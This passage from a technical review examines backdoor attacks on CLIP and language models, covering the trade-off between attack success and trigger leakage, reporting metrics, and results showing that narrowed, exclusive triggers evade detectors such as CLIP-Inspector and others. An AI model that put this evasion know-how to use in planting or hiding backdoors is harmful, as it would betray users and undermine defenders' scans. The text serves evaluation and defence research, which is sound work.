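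Even without noise, three versions would be weak evidence that success and leakage rise together, because the two would fall in the same order one time in six if they were unrelated. The versions also differ in which weights could change, so they don't trace the trade-off in the objective. Tracing it would require training the same part of the model several times with different values of $\lambda_s$.

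Xiang and colleagues report no experiment that removes any of the loss terms, so their results also don't show that the specificity term caused the low leakage. The clean term could have kept leakage low by itself, because it trains the frog text to match photographs of frogs strongly, and a strong match is hard for any other text to beat.

### When success and selectivity improve together

Attack success and selectivity can improve together. With more poisoned data, for example, the "banana" backdoor became both stronger and more selective, probably because the model learned to detect its trigger. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of vision-language models, found that attacks succeeded more often when the trigger's features were easier to separate from ordinary ones. In one failed backdoor, the success rate was 1.5% and the $F_1$ score for that separation was 19%.

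Longer triggers also improved both measures in the text-only agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. With four-word triggers, false activation fell to 0.1% in all three models, and their scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. The practical drawback is that the attacker has to get four words into the query instead of one.

A real trade-off begins when the model already detects the trigger well and narrowing the backdoor further lowers attack success. For example, training on correctly labelled near copies of the trigger left success unchanged in some of the earlier experiments and lowered it in others.

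### The same model in different uses

The balance also depends on how people use the model. Xiang and colleagues developed DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation) to test the same backdoored model in several uses, such as search, reranking a short list, and classification from image embeddings alone. For each use, the evaluator states which CLIP output the system reads, how the trigger could enter, what counts as a successful attack, and what to compare the result with.

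BadTextTower has strong effects wherever a system scores images against text. In one test, CLIP picked one image from each of 500 groups of six, each containing one airplane. The clean model with an ordinary query picked the airplane 24.8% of the time, while the backdoored model with the trigger picked it every time. This comparison changes both the model and the query, so it doesn't separate the trigger's effect from any general change in the model.

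The four versions also differ more in reranking than in QHR. The table shows how much the trigger raised the share of short lists with an airplane in first place:

| Part trained | QHR | Increase in reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 0.991 | 0.965 |
| Projection and embedding | 0.983 | 0.745 |
| Both encoders | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Visual-only control | 0.991 | 0.215 |

The projection version trades less than one percentage point of success for lower leakage when success is measured by QHR, but 22 points when it is measured by reranking. The control has the same QHR as the text-encoder version but less than a quarter of its effect in reranking. The reranking results don't include a leakage figure, so it isn't clear whether the stronger versions also reorder lists that contain no airplanes. An evaluator could test this by removing the airplanes and measuring how often the trigger changes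 the top-ranked picture.

Xiang and colleagues report an exposure of 0.0017 for systems that use only the image encoder, but their main results table marks the same case as not applicable. Not applicable makes more sense, because the trigger can't reach such a system. The image encoder is unchanged, so 0.0017 is probably the rate at which an ordinary classifier mistakes other things for airplanes. It confirms that the attack did no visible harm there, but it doesn't measure resistance to the trigger.

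Treating an undefined test as a zero can badly distort a summary. In that main table, BadTextTower scores 0.991, 1.000 and 0.965 in three uses, and three others are not applicable. The average over the valid tests is 0.985, but counting the other three as zeros would reduce it to 0.493 and make the model seem half as dangerous.

### Why narrow backdoors are harder to find

Leakage can help defenders. Many detection methods try to reconstruct the trigger by starting with a random pattern and gradually adjusting it until the model assigns most images containing it to one class. The result need not match the attacker's trigger, because any pattern that activates the backdoor will reveal it. If the backdoor responds to many near copies of the trigger, the search has more patterns it can find, and partial successes indicate how to adjust the current one. If the trigger is narrow, most patterns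 close to it have no effect, so the search has little information to guide its adjustments.

The Neural Cleanse results on traffic signs showed that source-specific backdoors cause similar problems. In text-only models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses, so a defender may not need to find the exact trigger.

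Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, tested what happens when an attacker deliberately narrows the trigger. Their detector reconstructs a faint image-wide pattern for each class and checks whether one class is unusually easy to reach. It gave the right verdict on 47 of 50 CLIP models, 40 of which had backdoors. They then trained a version of BadCLIP, the attack by Bai's group, to ignore near copies of its trigger. The table gives averages over ten datasets:

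| Measure | Standard BadCLIP | Narrowed BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, classes seen in training | 99.04% | 64.07% |
| Attack success, new classes | 96.70% | 48.02% |
| Clean accuracy, classes seen in training | 81.73% | 81.62% |
| Success of the reconstructed trigger | 95.28% | 69.77% |
| Models detected, out of 10 | 9 | 8 |

Narrowing the backdoor reduced the attack success rate by about a third on familiar classes and half on new ones, but clean accuracy barely reflected this drop. Narrowing also made the reconstructed triggers weaker, though the detector still found most of the backdoors. The count of eight may be slightly too high. Jindal and colleagues rejected the result for one dataset because the reconstructed trigger worked only 31% of the time, below their limit of 50%, but accepted another at 32%. Applying the limit to both would reduce the count to seven.

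On some datasets, the reconstructed trigger worked better than the attacker's own. On a set of food photographs, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 56% for the attacker's trigger on familiar classes. The test images were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that training had suppressed the effect of patterns close to the attacker's trigger while leaving other patterns able to produce the target class. A leakage test that uses only close copies of the trigger would miss those other patterns.

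*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of image classifiers, gives a reason to doubt Jindal and colleagues' conclusion that any attempt to avoid detection would harm the attack. It defines backdoor exclusivity by how much a trigger can change and still work. A score of 0% means the trigger works even after the largest change the pixel values allow, and 100% means only the exact trigger works. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, *BELT* raised exclusivity from 0% to between 84% and 87%, while attack success stayed at almost 100%. Several detection methods that had found the ordinary backdoor missed the more exclusive one.

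The type of trigger may explain why attack success fell by different amounts. A visible patch should be easier for a model to distinguish from altered copies than BadCLIP's trigger, which is a faint pattern over the whole image. Even with patches, though, the drop was not always negligible. In a separate test on 256 small models, one version of the method lowered average attack success from 99.73% to 85.27%. It also made those models harder for a detector to distinguish from clean ones. Given one backdoored and one clean model, the detector ranked the backdoored one as more suspicious 96% of the time before the change and 76% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

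The exclusivity score can also exaggerate the narrowing. Its formula raises the size of the largest tolerated change to a high power, so small differences in size become large differences in the score. In the CIFAR-10 test, the largest change that still activated the backdoor shrank by only 14% to 18%, while exclusivity rose by more than 80 points. An evaluator should report both the exclusivity score and the size of the largest tolerated change, along with how often changes of various sizes activate the backdoor.

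A narrow backdoor may leave traces beyond the inputs that activate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a text-only model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's detection method ranked that text second, although the text would not have activated the backdoor. Semantic drift near the target could similarly help defenders detect backdoors in multimodal models.

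When leakage is low, a backdoor is triggered by accident less often, but a defender also has less reason to trust a scan that finds nothing.

### What a single score conceals

Papers sometimes combine several measures into one number. Zhao and Wressnegger, for example, rank defences by the Defense Effectiveness Rate (DER). If $\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ is the drop in attack success and $\Delta\mathrm{ACC}$ the drop in clean accuracy,

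$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ACC})+1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing gets 50%, which may look like partial success to someone who doesn't know the formula. Similar scores can also describe very different outcomes, as in these results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of pictures in 200 classes:

| Defence and attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success after | DER |
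|---|---|---|---|
| ABL against Blend | 61.44% → 38.40% | 0.00% | 88.30% |
| V&B against LF | 61.40% → 61.91% | 17.87% | 89.98% |

The ABL model has no working backdoor but has lost more than a third of its accuracy. The V&B model is as accurate as before, but the trigger still works almost one time in five. A hospital and a photo-sharing site might reasonably choose differently, but neither could make that choice from the DER. The DER also doesn't measure leakage, so a defence would not score lower for making the backdoor respond to more near copies of the trigger.

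Averages are especially bad at showing differences in leakage because leakage values are so small. Averaging QHR, clean accuracy and one minus leakage for the four versions of BadTextTower would give scores ranging only from 0.985 to 0.989. The control leaks almost five times as much as the text-encoder version, but this changes its average by only 0.003.

A combined figure is easier to interpret if it measures something specific, such as the share of attracted images that are on target. In the earlier example of a million images, this share was 29% for the text encoder, and it would be 41% for the projection version, 20% for both encoders and 8% for the control. Small differences in leakage can therefore matter a great deal. Uncertainty about leakage also makes the share uncertain. For the text encoder, the leakage interval alone is consistent with a share anywhere from 21% to 41%.

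### A minimal joint report

Reporting the measures separately avoids these problems, provided that all of them describe the same model and use the same matched clean reference. Evaluators who choose a different baseline for each measure can make almost any attack look harmless. In their study of connectors, Wang and colleagues come fairly close to a joint report by giving attack success, caption quality, false activation and the change in weights, with a clean connector for comparison.

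The report should begin by stating what the attacker wants, including whether the backdoor is source-specific and whether near copies should work. Otherwise readers can't tell leakage from success. The next table shows what such a report would contain for BadTextTower, with the published figures filled in:

| Measure | Backdoored model | Clean reference | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered text on airplanes (QHR) | 991 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000* | 3 |
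| Triggered text on the eight other classes (OTL-ex-source) | About 19 of 8,000 | Not reported | 1 |
| Triggered text on automobiles | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Trigger in front of other class texts | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Near copies of "xbtd" (NLR) | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Part of the trigger | Not applicable | Not applicable | – |
| Plain automobile text on airplanes (false activation) | Not reported | Not reported | – |
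| Clean accuracy, all classes | 9,797 of 10,000 | Not reported | 3 |
| Clean accuracy, each class | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Mean drift of plain texts | 0.0627 | Not reported | 1 |

*This figure comes from the original text encoder, without matched training.

Partial-trigger success doesn't apply because the trigger has only one part.

Evaluations should report every rate with its count, denominator and 95% interval. They should list the results of each training run separately, since an average can hide one run that behaves very differently. Publishing the outcome for each test image would let others compare two models on the images where they disagree. Evaluations should also report drift separately for texts near the target, near the source and unrelated to either. If people will use the model in several ways, evaluations should give success and leakage in a separate row for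 each use.

Most of the gaps in the table would take little work to fill. Testing the trigger on automobiles, in front of other texts or with one letter changed requires just the saved model and the test images that Xiang and colleagues already used. Only the matched reference and the repeated runs would require more training.
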